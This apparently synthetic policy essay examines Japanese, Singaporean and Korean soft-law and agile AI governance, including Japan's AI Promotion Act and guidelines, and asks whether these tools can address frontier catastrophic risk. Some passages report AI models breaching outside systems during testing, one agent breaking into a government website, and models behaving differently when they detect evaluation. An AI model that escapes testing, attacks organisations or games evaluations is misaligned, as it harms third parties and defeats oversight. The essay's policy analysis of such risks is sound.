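# Soft law and agile AI governance in Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and its capacity for frontier catastrophic risk

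## What Japan, Singapore and South Korea are trying to govern

Japan, Singapore and South Korea govern artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through guidelines, testing tools, supervised trials and short statutes with small penalties or none. Officials started in the late 2010s, when they worried about AI that screened job applicants, scored borrowers and recognised faces. They wanted companies to adopt such systems quickly and fix the faults that appeared in use. Far more capable models have arrived since, nearly all of the strongest from American and Chinese companies, and some of the harms people now fear from them would be irreversible.

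### Soft law, hard law and framework acts

Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that a government issues or backs but cannot enforce with penalties. Hard law means legal duties that a state backs with orders, fines or other sanctions. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2019 is an example of soft law. A company that ignores it may lose customers, and its conduct may also break a statute, such as one on personal data, but no official can fine it for ignoring the framework.

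A framework act falls somewhere between soft and hard law. It is a statute that sets principles, institutions and a few duties, and leaves the detail to decrees and guidelines. Japan and South Korea each have one, but the two are less alike than the label suggests. Japan's parliament enacted its AI law on 28 May 2025. The OECD's entry on it in a database of national AI policies, *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), describes a "fundamental law" without detailed compliance obligations or penalties. The entry also lists the Act as binding, because the government has to draw up a national AI plan, while businesses are only expected to follow official policy.

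South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to hard law. It imposes obligations on safety, transparency and user protection, so the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their products against it before launching in Korea. But according to the agency's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the Korean science ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious social harm such as loss of life. Singapore has so far had no general AI statute.

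### Frontier models and the companies around them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can leave the frontier without changing, because a rival releases a better one. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act similarly defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

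A developer trains a model, a provider offers it as a service, and a deployer uses it in its own product or work. OpenAI is both developer and provider of the models behind ChatGPT, and a bank in Nagoya that uses one of them to answer customers is a deployer. National laws draw these lines differently. The EU definition of "provider" includes anyone who develops a system or model and puts it on the market under their own name, so EU law has almost no separate category for developers. It also uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds a system on a model, whether its own or another company's. A start-up that sells hiring software built on an American model would be a downstream provider, and the employer who buys the software would be the deployer.

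The effect of guidance depends largely on which of these companies a government addresses. Guidance for deployers reaches thousands of domestic businesses that officials can contact, visit and, if necessary, publicly criticize. But only a handful of developers know what a frontier model can do, and almost all of them are abroad.

### Brussels and Washington

The European Union's binding duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand information and access to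 a model, require safety measures, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers only when talking is not enough.

The United States relies on developers' safety promises, courts that can award damages after a harm, and state legislatures, some of which have stepped in where Congress has not. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). Critics find Congress's inaction alarming. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers told the Senate in September that the companies' transparency commitments "reach only as far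 as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

Both of these poles have moved, which complicates the middle path between them that commentators often ascribe to Tokyo, Singapore and Seoul. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier bills before Congress in early December, each of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A government in Asia that has not changed its voluntary guidance since 2024 may now ask less of a frontier developer than California does.

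European legislators have meanwhile postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk systems include recruitment software. The Commission can therefore already act against the provider of a frontier model over systemic risk, but the high-risk rules will not apply to an employer's hiring tool until December 2027.

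### A hiring chatbot and a power grid

Suppose a supermarket chain in Osaka uses a chatbot on its careers page to question and rank applicants, and the chatbot marks down women who have taken time off to raise children. The chain's decision to use it this way is a large part of the cause. The model may have absorbed the bias from its training data, but it would have harmed no applicant if the chain had used it to write shelf labels. The first to notice are probably rejected applicants, a personnel manager who compares the figures, or a labour inspector, all of them inside Japan. The chain can then switch the chatbot off, review the applications again and pay compensation. An applicant who lost a year's wages does not get the year back, which is a serious wrong, but the damage is limited and the next version of the chatbot can be improved in response.

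Now suppose a criminal group uses a general-purpose model to find a flaw in the control software of a regional power grid, write the attack code and shut down the substations in January. The attacker causes the harm, helped by a capability that a developer created and failed to keep out of the attacker's hands. There may be no deployer involved. The grid operator may never have bought any AI, in which case guidance on using AI responsibly would not have applied to it.

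People would also find out in a different order. The developer could have learned of the capability months earlier by testing the model, and might catch the attackers' requests in its logs. The government of the country under attack may not learn of it until the power fails. If the attackers used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even the developer would not see their requests. Engineers can restore the power, though replacing large transformers can take more than a year. The deaths in hospitals and unheated homes would be permanent, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies of the model.

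Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death, collapse of critical infrastructure or lasting loss of human control, rather than harm to individual users. A long winter blackout across a region would count, but the supermarket case is well outside this definition.

European law's definition of a "serious incident", in Article 3, covers both breaches of the obligations that protect fundamental rights and "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Only the infrastructure item contains the word "irreversible". An outage that engineers reverse by the evening would not meet that item, though a death during the outage would count under another.

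The line between the cases blurs because thousands of employers may build on one model, and a bias in it would then turn up in all their hiring tools at once. The Korean reporter 김 (2026) writes in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that the EU starts managing risk at the development stage because of this spread from one model into many services. But discrimination on that scale would still leave records, and employers could switch the tools off.

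Events in 2026 bear on who first sees dangerous behaviour in AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they happened in tests, before any customer had deployed the models, and outsiders depended heavily on the developers for an account of them. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, reportedly in part to learn whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). According to 김, OpenAI notified Australia's government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government judged that the company had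 disclosed too little.

European law may not cover such incidents. The Act exempts research, and in October lawyers doubted whether the Commission could treat a failure during internal testing as a breach. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is nevertheless preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Instruments based on the use of a finished product are even harder to apply to these incidents, because no finished product was in use.

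### Who builds the models, and who supplies the parts

South Korea has the strongest model builders of the three countries. Naver, LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage all train their own large models, and in 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for public support in building national ones. Korean businesses and consumers still use American models heavily. Korea's leverage over the global AI industry comes from memory chips, as SK hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors in AI chips.

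In Japan, NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks train models, generally smaller than the leading American ones and often aimed at Japanese-language work. The country mainly uses foreign frontier models, as its officials recognize. When a government panel outlined new duties for providers of advanced AI in November 2026, it apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026). Chipmakers elsewhere depend on Japan for silicon wafers, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits onto them, and some of the machines that coat and inspect them.

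Of the three countries, Singapore depends most on foreign models. Its national AI programme publishes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and made several versions by further training foreign open-weight models. Singaporean officials estimate that the country makes about a tenth of the world's chips, but most are not the advanced processors used to train frontier models. Singapore matters more as a place where international companies keep data centres and regional offices, and sell and test products.

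None of the three countries is home to any of the most advanced AI developers. Each has parts or a market that those developers or their suppliers want, but supplying memory chips does not by itself let a ministry in Seoul know what a model in California can do.

### From 2019 to November 2026

The rules have changed quickly, and a description that was accurate in 2024 can be badly wrong now.

| Date | Event |
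|---|---|
| January 2019 | Singapore publishes its Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. |
| May 2022 | Singapore launches AI Verify, a toolkit with which companies test their own AI systems. |
| April 2024 | Two Japanese ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business. |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies make voluntary frontier safety commitments. |
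| December 2024 | South Korea's National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act. |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan's parliament enacts the AI Promotion Act. |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea's Act and its enforcement decree take effect. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face. |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models. |
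| 27 November 2026 | A Japanese government panel outlines a bill with duties and penalties for providers of advanced AI. |

The Japanese bill is still an outline, and parliament has not received it. Even so, it is a considerable change for a country whose AI law was eighteen months old and had no penalties. Jiji Press reports that the existing law lets the government investigate AI providers and give them guidance, that these powers are seen as weak, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks are increasing. Under the outline, providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against such attacks.

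AI could also cause a catastrophe by routes other than cyberattack, and Singapore and South Korea face this risk as well as Japan. Most of the models capable of causing one will come from companies whose laboratories are outside all three countries. Do the three countries' guidelines, tests, trials and framework acts give their governments any way to foresee such a catastrophe, measure the danger, stop it or survive it?

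## Agile governance and what it assumes about errors

Agile governance means setting goals instead of detailed rules, then repeatedly revising how to meet them as evidence comes in. The term comes from software development, where agile programmers expect the specification to change, so they build, test and rewrite in short rounds. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed this approach into a theory of government. A study group of academics, lawyers and executives under the ministry published its first *Governance Innovation* report in 2020, a second in 2021 and a commentary on both in 2022.

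All three reports predate ChatGPT. The group had in mind what the Japanese government calls Society 5.0, in which connected machines collect data and act on it, so software can refuse a loan or steer a car without human involvement.

### Six steps and two loops

The second report (METI, 2021) sets out a six-step cycle that any "governing actor" can run, whether a ministry, a company or a civic group. For example, a regional bank could run it when it wants a model to score loan applications.

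1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The bank looks up past failures of similar systems, finds out what applicants will accept, and asks whether its own staff know enough to run the model.
2. **Set goals.** It decides, say, that approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women should differ by no more than two percentage points.
3. **Design the system.** "System" covers the organisation and its rules as well as the software, so the bank also settles who may overrule the model and how a refused applicant can appeal.
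4. **Operate it.** Staff monitor the results, in real time if they can, and tell the people affected what the system is for and what risks it carries.
5. **Evaluate it.** If the gap between men and women turns out to be six points, the bank goes back to the design.
6. **Analyse the conditions again.** If they have changed enough, the bank revises the goals themselves.

The bank uses the inner loop, which runs from design through operation to evaluation and back, to check whether it is meeting its goals. In the outer loop, it checks whether those goals are still the right ones. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a chatbot that interviews applicants. The gap may stay under two points, but applicants are now telling the chatbot about their illnesses and divorces, so the bank needs a new goal for what information the chatbot may retain.

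Goals change at different speeds. In the commentary, METI (2022) puts constitutional values at the top of a hierarchy of goals, where they develop slowly through public deliberation. The cycle runs quickly only at lower levels, for a particular service such as drone delivery.

METI applied the cycle to AI companies in guidelines issued in July 2021 and revised six months later. The revised version, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022), is not legally binding. It lists "action targets" that follow the six steps and gives hypothetical examples of companies carrying them out. Under the guidelines, a company that sets no AI goals because its systems seem nearly harmless should be ready to explain that judgement, and people independent of a system's design should check that the management around it works. A company may also decide at the first step not to build the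 system. The guidelines later became part of the 2024 AI Guidelines for Business, in which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications justifies non-binding goals by arguing that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation.

### Neighbouring ideas, and the place of penalties

Soft law is defined by not being legally binding, while agility depends on how a rule is revised. A voluntary code that nobody has revisited since 2015 is soft but not agile, and a statute with fines can be agile if officials keep reviewing it against evidence. Under self-regulation, companies write and police their own rules. METI also gives companies the central role, but it wants the law to set minimum goals and outsiders to judge the results. It calls this co-regulation.

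METI treats the plan-do-check-act cycle from quality control as the inner loop of agile governance, and adds the outer loop and the obligation to account to outsiders. It expects a round of governance to take longer than a round of agile programming, which usually lasts between a week and a month.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) is mainly about enforcement. In their model, the regulator starts with persuasion and, for as long as a company resists, moves up a pyramid of sanctions from warnings to fines to the loss of a licence. The rule being enforced could be one that hasn't changed in thirty years, whereas METI is more concerned with whether the rule still makes sense.

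Experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described in the European Union, is closer to agile governance. A central body and local units agree on broad goals, the local units try their own ways of reaching them, peers compare the results, and everyone then revises both methods and goals. Much of the learning comes from the comparison, but a company can run METI's cycle alone and measure itself only against goals it chose. It may then never learn what a rival found out.

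An agile regime can also include penalties, and METI's study group wanted some severe ones. The 2021 report proposes fines tied to turnover, with steep reductions for a company that finds a problem itself, reports it, helps investigators and prevents a repeat. The 2022 commentary sketches what should happen after an accident. If the company could have foreseen the accident, it would hand over information and pay compensation. If nobody could have foreseen it, prosecutors would hold off while the company cooperated and promised improvements. A company that refused to cooperate would face heavy fines and could lose its certification.

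The scheme is most lenient towards accidents that nobody foresaw, because METI feared that strict liability for everything would discourage innovation. A frontier developer's liability would depend heavily on what counts as foreseeable, since developers have themselves warned about catastrophic misuse. A company also can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and METI doubts that insurance will work where nobody can calculate the probability of harm. Japan's 2025 AI law adopted none of these penalties.

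### The argument, premise by premise

The case for agile governance runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology changes faster than legislators can write and amend statutes.
2. Companies know more about their systems than the state does.
3. Goals are more stable than detailed rules.
4. People will notice errors and correct them.
5. Therefore the state should set goals, leave the means to companies, and revise both as it learns.

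The claim about speed is plausible. By METI's dates, Germany had petrol cars for 23 years before it had a motor traffic law, whereas 5G networks came about five years after 4G. But knowing what a rule should say is often harder than changing it. Officials change rules all the time, and METI itself cites a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 changes to laws and regulations worldwide in 2019, or 217 every working day.

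Companies know more than regulators, and for frontier models the gap is very large. This is at least as strong a reason to make companies disclose what they know as it is to give them discretion. METI cites the case of a former Facebook employee who in 2021 accused the company of putting profit first while knowing that its services could do harm. According to the documents she disclosed, the company's research had found that 17% of teenage girls said Instagram made eating disorders worse. If her account is right, the company had the information but lacked the motive to act on it.

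METI thinks that concrete goals keep changing along with technology and that only very abstract ones, such as happiness and liberty, stay the same. Goals that abstract give engineers little guidance. The premise that goals are stable still holds in a weaker form, because a goal such as preventing thieves from copying the model will outlast any particular list of security measures.

METI writes that societies "need to tolerate failures" and keep updating their governance as they learn. The 2021 report argues that self-driving cars may reduce accidents overall, but software that works statistically will always cause some, and a law that tried to eliminate every one would do more harm by holding back innovation than it would prevent. METI would rather compensate victims promptly and improve the system.

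Agile governance works under four conditions: someone must notice the error, the error must be reversible, it must spread more slowly than people can react, and whoever notices it must be able to fix it or make someone else fix it.

Agile governance can work even when an error permanently harms its victims, as long as society can still use the lesson and is willing to accept the harm. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the carmaker and the regulator can learn from the death and prevent others. Governments might also learn a great deal from a regional blackout that killed tens of thousands of people, but none would accept that many deaths for the lesson.

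The cycle treats the two kinds of harm very differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants in its first quarter and each quarterly review halves the number, the total stays below 2,000 however long the bank keeps the model, and the bank can compensate them all. If a technology carries a 2% chance each year of a regional catastrophe, with no smaller warnings first, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% (0.98^10). A regulator who went by the record would probably see a clean decade and conclude that the rules were working.

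### A biased model, a stolen model and a hidden one

The biased loan model meets the conditions fairly well, as the supermarket's hiring chatbot would. The harm builds over months, so a bank that reviews the model quarterly has time to compare outcomes across groups and change it. In its checklist, METI asks developers whether they have kept earlier models that could replace the current one if a problem occurs, though this helps only if the earlier model was fairer. But a bank that never compares groups could go on discriminating for years, so even in this easy case agile governance may need an outsider with the right to inspect the model.

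If someone copies the weights (the trained parameters) of a frontier model from the developer's servers, the developer may spot the theft in its logs the next morning or may never find out. The thieves can pass the file on within hours, and restoring an earlier version on the developer's servers does nothing about the copies. METI made the same point about commercial data in 2021, when it said that once the data is out, "it cannot be put back in". The people who notice the misuse might be police officers in Busan or engineers at a water company, but neither they nor the developer can withdraw the model.

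Such a leak has happened on a small scale. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, someone posted them for anyone to download. The copies stayed in circulation. LLaMA was too weak to do great harm, so other developers learned a lesson about security without serious consequences. They would learn the same lesson from the leak of a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, but the harm could be far greater.

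A model that its developer uses only internally is the hardest of the three to observe. METI's guidelines formally cover it, because they define a developer to include a company that builds a system for its own use. But most of the signals that drive the cycle are missing, because there are no customers to complain or journalists to test the product, and the independent evaluators may work for the same company. If the model writes the company's code or manages its computers, a fault could spread through those systems before the safety committee next meets. Only the developer can switch the model off, as long as it still has control, and it also has the most to lose commercially by doing so. Outsiders became involved in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 because the models got into other organisations' systems, but a government would have nothing to evaluate if a failure stayed inside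 the laboratory.

### Learning without the accident

METI did not intend agile governance to handle every risk by trial and error. Before anyone designs the rules for a particular product, someone has to decide which risks companies should manage and which need regulation, a step METI calls the "governance of governance". METI accepts that detailed rules may suit activities with an extremely high risk of accidents, such as nuclear power plants. A minister could put frontier models in that class without abandoning agile governance, but would have to do so before the first disaster, based on forecasts and tests, while the companies that know most argue about how to interpret them.

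Defenders of agile governance can fairly reply that people also learn from near misses. METI proposes a hub that collects data on accidents and near misses. The government could require providers to carry insurance and have the insurers pool what they learn, or it could make data-sharing a condition of certification. The obstacle, which METI acknowledges in its own AI guidelines, is that companies may regard an unpublished near miss as valuable experience, or even as intellectual property. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI opened in 2020, already listed more than 1,000 incidents that year. But such collections draw mostly on public material such as news reports and research papers, so they include a near miss inside a laboratory only if the laboratory discloses it. Airline pilots report their near misses partly because American regulators have offered leniency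 in return since the 1970s. An AI hub would probably need a similar arrangement, or a legal duty to report.

Drills are useful in a different way, since they test the response to an emergency without anyone having to predict its cause. A grid operator that rehearses a winter blackout may discover that a hospital's generators have fuel for only one day, which is worth knowing whether or not an attacker uses AI to cause the blackout.

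Model evaluations are the closest substitute for learning from an accident. A tester can show that a model is able to write working attack code before anyone has used that ability. But testers need access, ideally before release and also to models that the developer never releases. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and testers look only for dangers they have thought of. Finding a danger also does not stop it if the developer is free to ignore the result and the government has no power to act on it.

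Fixed rules go out of date, as defenders of agile governance often point out, but so do guidelines. METI concedes that officials can revise guidelines more often than laws and still fail to keep up with the technology. Prescribed methods go out of date fastest. A duty to tell the government within a day that someone has stolen a model's weights would still make sense several generations of models later, and it could carry a fine from the start. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a reason to write rules as goals, but not to leave out penalties or wait for a failure before acting.

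### "Responsible agile governance"

The cabinet returned to the idea on 14 July 2026, after AI agents that plan and act on their own had spread quickly. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) calls for "responsible agile governance" and divides it into three kinds of response. The institutional response is to keep reviewing laws and systems, including the AI law itself, as the technology changes. The technical response is for developers to build control functions into their models and for evaluators to test the models against technical standards. The organisational response is for companies and public bodies to follow incidents, train their staff and settle who is responsible for what.

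Parts of the plan are closer to product development than to METI's theory. The Cabinet Office describes its agile response as running the plan-do-check-act cycle in the spirit of a "perpetual beta", and it wants organisations to try things first without worrying about being infallible. In METI's terms, that is only the inner loop. The continuing review of the AI law belongs to the outer loop, which the government has shown it can run quickly. It replaced the first Basic Plan when that plan was less than seven months old. The Cabinet Office promises yearly updates for the foreseeable future in the *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026).

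The plan also includes measures to be taken before any disaster occurs. The Cabinet Office wants Japan's AI Safety Institute, the government-backed body that tests models, to evaluate frontier AI proactively to deter threats to national security. The institute is also to collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities from abroad, and ministries are to use its results in their rules. The government will also use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems. These measures are a serious attempt to get evidence before an accident, but a cabinet plan cannot oblige a company in California to hand over a model or hold back its release. The panel outlined binding duties four months later.

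## Guidance without penalties: Japan's guidelines and AI Promotion Act

As of early December 2026, Japan has no general AI rule that carries a penalty. Businesses must obey ordinary law, such as criminal and employment law, whether or not they use AI. Of the two instruments that deal specifically with AI, the AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary, and the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) requires businesses to cooperate with the government but has no sanction for those that don't.

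### The AI Guidelines for Business

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI published the first version of the Guidelines in April 2024 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The Guidelines are for any business that develops, provides or uses AI, with a separate list of actions for each group. An "AI user" here is a business, so the term roughly matches "deployer".

Ten principles apply to all of them. The government's AI Strategy Team (2024) lists them in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* as human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. These are goals in the sense of agile governance. The fairness principle doesn't specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable in the rankings from the Osaka supermarket chain's hiring chatbot, or how to measure it. To help, the ministries supply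 checklists and worksheets that companies fill in themselves.

A ten-page section of the annex describes the risks under about twenty headings, including data poisoning, false output, leaks of confidential information, overdependence and disinformation. The ministries say that a risk is not in itself a reason to hold back from developing or using AI. They want companies to weigh risks against benefits and then use AI actively, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), a Japanese news report.

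In version 1.2, the ministries added risks from AI agents and from "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. An agent may do things nobody intended, give attackers more ways in, be hard to control because it is complex, or write malicious code. The ministries recommend building in points where a person must decide, and giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. For example, a travel company's agent might reserve seats by itself but need a clerk's approval to pay for them.

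The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has since conceded that these additions are basic and that it appended them to text about older kinds of AI. In October it began work on a new version, due in March 2027. This version will explain separately to developers, providers and users how to limit an agent's permissions and stop it when it malfunctions (日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026)).

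The nine-member working group revising the list of risks includes people from SoftBank, Rakuten and the insurer Tokio Marine, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The group's rules make publication the norm, yet its secretariat has withheld the explanatory papers for all three meetings so far, as 日本時事新聞 complains, so outsiders can't tell whether the draft list includes catastrophic misuse.

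The Guidelines include a separate set of items for businesses that deal with advanced AI systems, which follows the principles and code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. Under the code, developers should test a system before release, watch for misuse afterwards and protect the model's weights. A developer that followed it carefully would do much of what safety researchers recommend. But the Guidelines set no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, and no official is responsible for checking that the tests took place.

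### Why the panels preferred existing law

Japanese policymakers considered going further. In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wrote a working draft, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, in which they asked whether frontier models needed a law. Two months later, the party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* recommended soft law with the minimum necessary hard law. Three of the five people who wrote the working draft (Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai) now sit on the seven-member working group that outlined binding duties in November 2026.

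In a May 2024 paper, the AI Strategy Team gave several reasons for relying on guidance. It argued that Japan's ageing population makes AI necessary to offset labour shortages, that legislation lags behind the technology, and that detailed rules may deter innovation. Rules would also be hard to enforce in cyberspace against developers that ignored them. But the team left open whether developers of large general-purpose models should have legal duties. It suggested that, if so, a statute could set basic duties on risk and disclosure, and a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute could work out the details with industry. The team warned that officials who could not understand the models on their own might become captive to the companies they regulated.

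In their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the government's AI Strategy Council and its AI Institutional Study Group acknowledged that penalties make a rule easier to enforce. But they argued that a penalty needs a precisely defined offence, which takes time to write, and that it can hold back the field it covers. They also thought that Japanese companies generally take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them avoid useful research and products. They concluded that the law should regulate only where the state can't expect voluntary efforts from companies.

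The panels cited an international survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% wanted regulation. But existing law had already worked in some cases. Police had used it against people who put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or swindled victims with invented female characters.

The report matches fourteen risks with the laws that apply to them. For biased hiring, it lists employment law among others, so an applicant marked down by the supermarket's chatbot would have legal grounds to complain. For cyberattacks, it lists the criminal law on malicious programs and the law against unauthorised access. These laws let prosecutors charge whoever attacked the power grid, if the police can find and reach them, but don't require developers to test whether their models can help with such an attack.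 The panels entered "none" for the final risk, which is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, escapes human control.

They left AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks for the ministries responsible for security to consider further. They also said the state should consider regulating AI that causes grave harm or is highly likely to. This test allows for regulation before an accident, but it fits catastrophic risk badly. Few governments would knowingly accept a 2% chance each year of a regional catastrophe, yet that chance is too low to count as "highly likely".

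The Act is based on one of the panels' arguments, that a statutory duty has some effect on domestic and foreign businesses even without a penalty. The panels wanted a legal basis for asking companies for information, because the government could not investigate serious incidents without the companies' help.

### The Act, article by article

The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Most of its 28 articles and two supplementary articles concern the government's own work.

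| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 2 | Defines AI technology by its ability to stand in for human cognition, inference and judgement. |
| Article 7 | Businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient, and must cooperate with national and local policy. |
| Article 10 | The government takes the legislative and financial measures that AI policy requires. |
| Article 13 | The government draws up a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI. |
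| Article 16 | The government collects information, analyses cases of harm, and gives guidance and advice. |
| Article 18 | The government adopts a Basic Plan. |
| Article 19 | Creates the AI Strategic Headquarters, with the prime minister at its head and every cabinet minister as a member. |
| Article 25 | The Headquarters may ask anyone for cooperation when it especially needs it. |
| Supplementary Article 2 | The government reviews how the Act is working as the world changes, and takes further measures if necessary. |

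The definition in Article 2 contains no threshold of capability or training compute, so the Act treats a supermarket's chatbot and a frontier model alike. The Act also does not clearly limit its territorial reach. The law firm White & Case notes in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* that the government considers the Article 13 guideline to apply to overseas companies too.

Article 7 is the closest the Act comes to regulating business. It requires companies to cooperate with government policies. White & Case write that companies must "comply", but the Japanese verb means "cooperate", as in the Cabinet Office's summary of the Act, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). A company that refuses to help is failing to do what the statute requires, but the Act gives officials no power to fine it or issue an order.

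The Headquarters adopted the Article 13 guideline on 19 December 2025. Much of it restates the Guidelines for Business in more general terms: companies should match precautions to risks, involve the people affected, manage AI from development through use, and respond in an agile way. The new guideline also covers the state and the public, and encourages the public to learn about AI and use it responsibly.

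*ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要* outlines the cycle that the Cabinet Office planned around the guideline. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate models, officials would use its evaluations in Article 16 inquiries, and ministries would revise their guidance in response to the results. The scheme resembles METI's two loops but is backed by a statute. It still depends on businesses to give the government information voluntarily.

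Under Article 16, the government gathers information on AI research and use at home and abroad. It also analyses cases in which someone infringed people's rights or interests by developing or using AI for an improper purpose or by an inappropriate method. Based on its findings, it gives businesses guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". That phrase doesn't give officials the power to fine a company or ban its model, although it sounds open-ended.

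### Two Basic Plans and a week for comments

A Basic Plan is an instruction from the cabinet to the rest of the government. It assigns measures to ministries by name and identifies the lead ministry when several share a measure. The Cabinet Office could be criticised for neglecting a task in the plan, but the plan gives companies no comparable tasks.

The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a Japanese law firm, list its principles as balancing innovation with risk, responding quickly through a plan-do-check-act cycle, and coordinating domestic and international policy. According to White & Case, the draft AI budget for 2026 was 502.7 billion yen. The government set aside 455.9 billion of this for building up Japan's ability to develop AI, including 387.3 billion for a model aimed at robots and physical AI. AI governance was to receive 1.1 billion,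 or about 0.2%. Writing guidance takes less money than training models, but testing other companies' frontier models and investigating incidents also requires skilled people and computers.

In July 2026 the cabinet replaced the plan with one that gives more attention to AI agents and to avoiding dependence on particular foreign suppliers, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Under the June draft, the Cabinet Office was to use Article 16 inquiries more flexibly and quickly.

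Businesses had less than a week to comment on that draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, which represents technology companies among others, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that this was far too short for a plan with such wide effects, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guideline. The association acknowledged that the government was not legally obliged to invite comments on the plan. But the government had allowed about four weeks for comments on the panels' 2025 report and received 4,557, according to the panels' *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025).

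The complaint matters to more than lobbyists because agile governance depends on outsiders noticing mistakes, and an engineer who spots a flaw in a draft needs time to explain it. A government that revises its plan every few months but gives outsiders only a few days to read it may repeat its errors more often.

### What happened when the government asked

Ministers had sexual deepfakes in mind when they described Article 16 to parliament. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya asked whether the bill would help to prevent child sexual abuse material made with generative AI.

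The minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, answered that the authorities would first use existing criminal law. If that was difficult and people's rights were at risk, he said, the government would investigate under Article 16 and give guidance and advice (国会まるごとナビ, a site that tracks parliamentary debates).

The best-known case since then concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, confirmed that the government was investigating Grok over sexualised and other inappropriate images and was exploring legal measures, according to MEXC's *Japan Investigates Musk's Grok AI Service Over Inappropriate Content* (2026). Officials can question a company without a statute, and it is unclear whether they relied on Article 16 here. The government does not appear to have published any findings. Several other governments were pressing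 xAI over the same kind of images at the time, so even a prompt improvement in Grok would be weak evidence of Japan's influence.

In its outline of 18 November 2026, the working group reviewing the Act stated that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The group named neither the businesses nor the inquiries, as 日本時事新聞 reported the next day. It also gave no total, so the rate of non-cooperation is unknown. The failures do show that a company can decline to answer despite its duty under Article 7.

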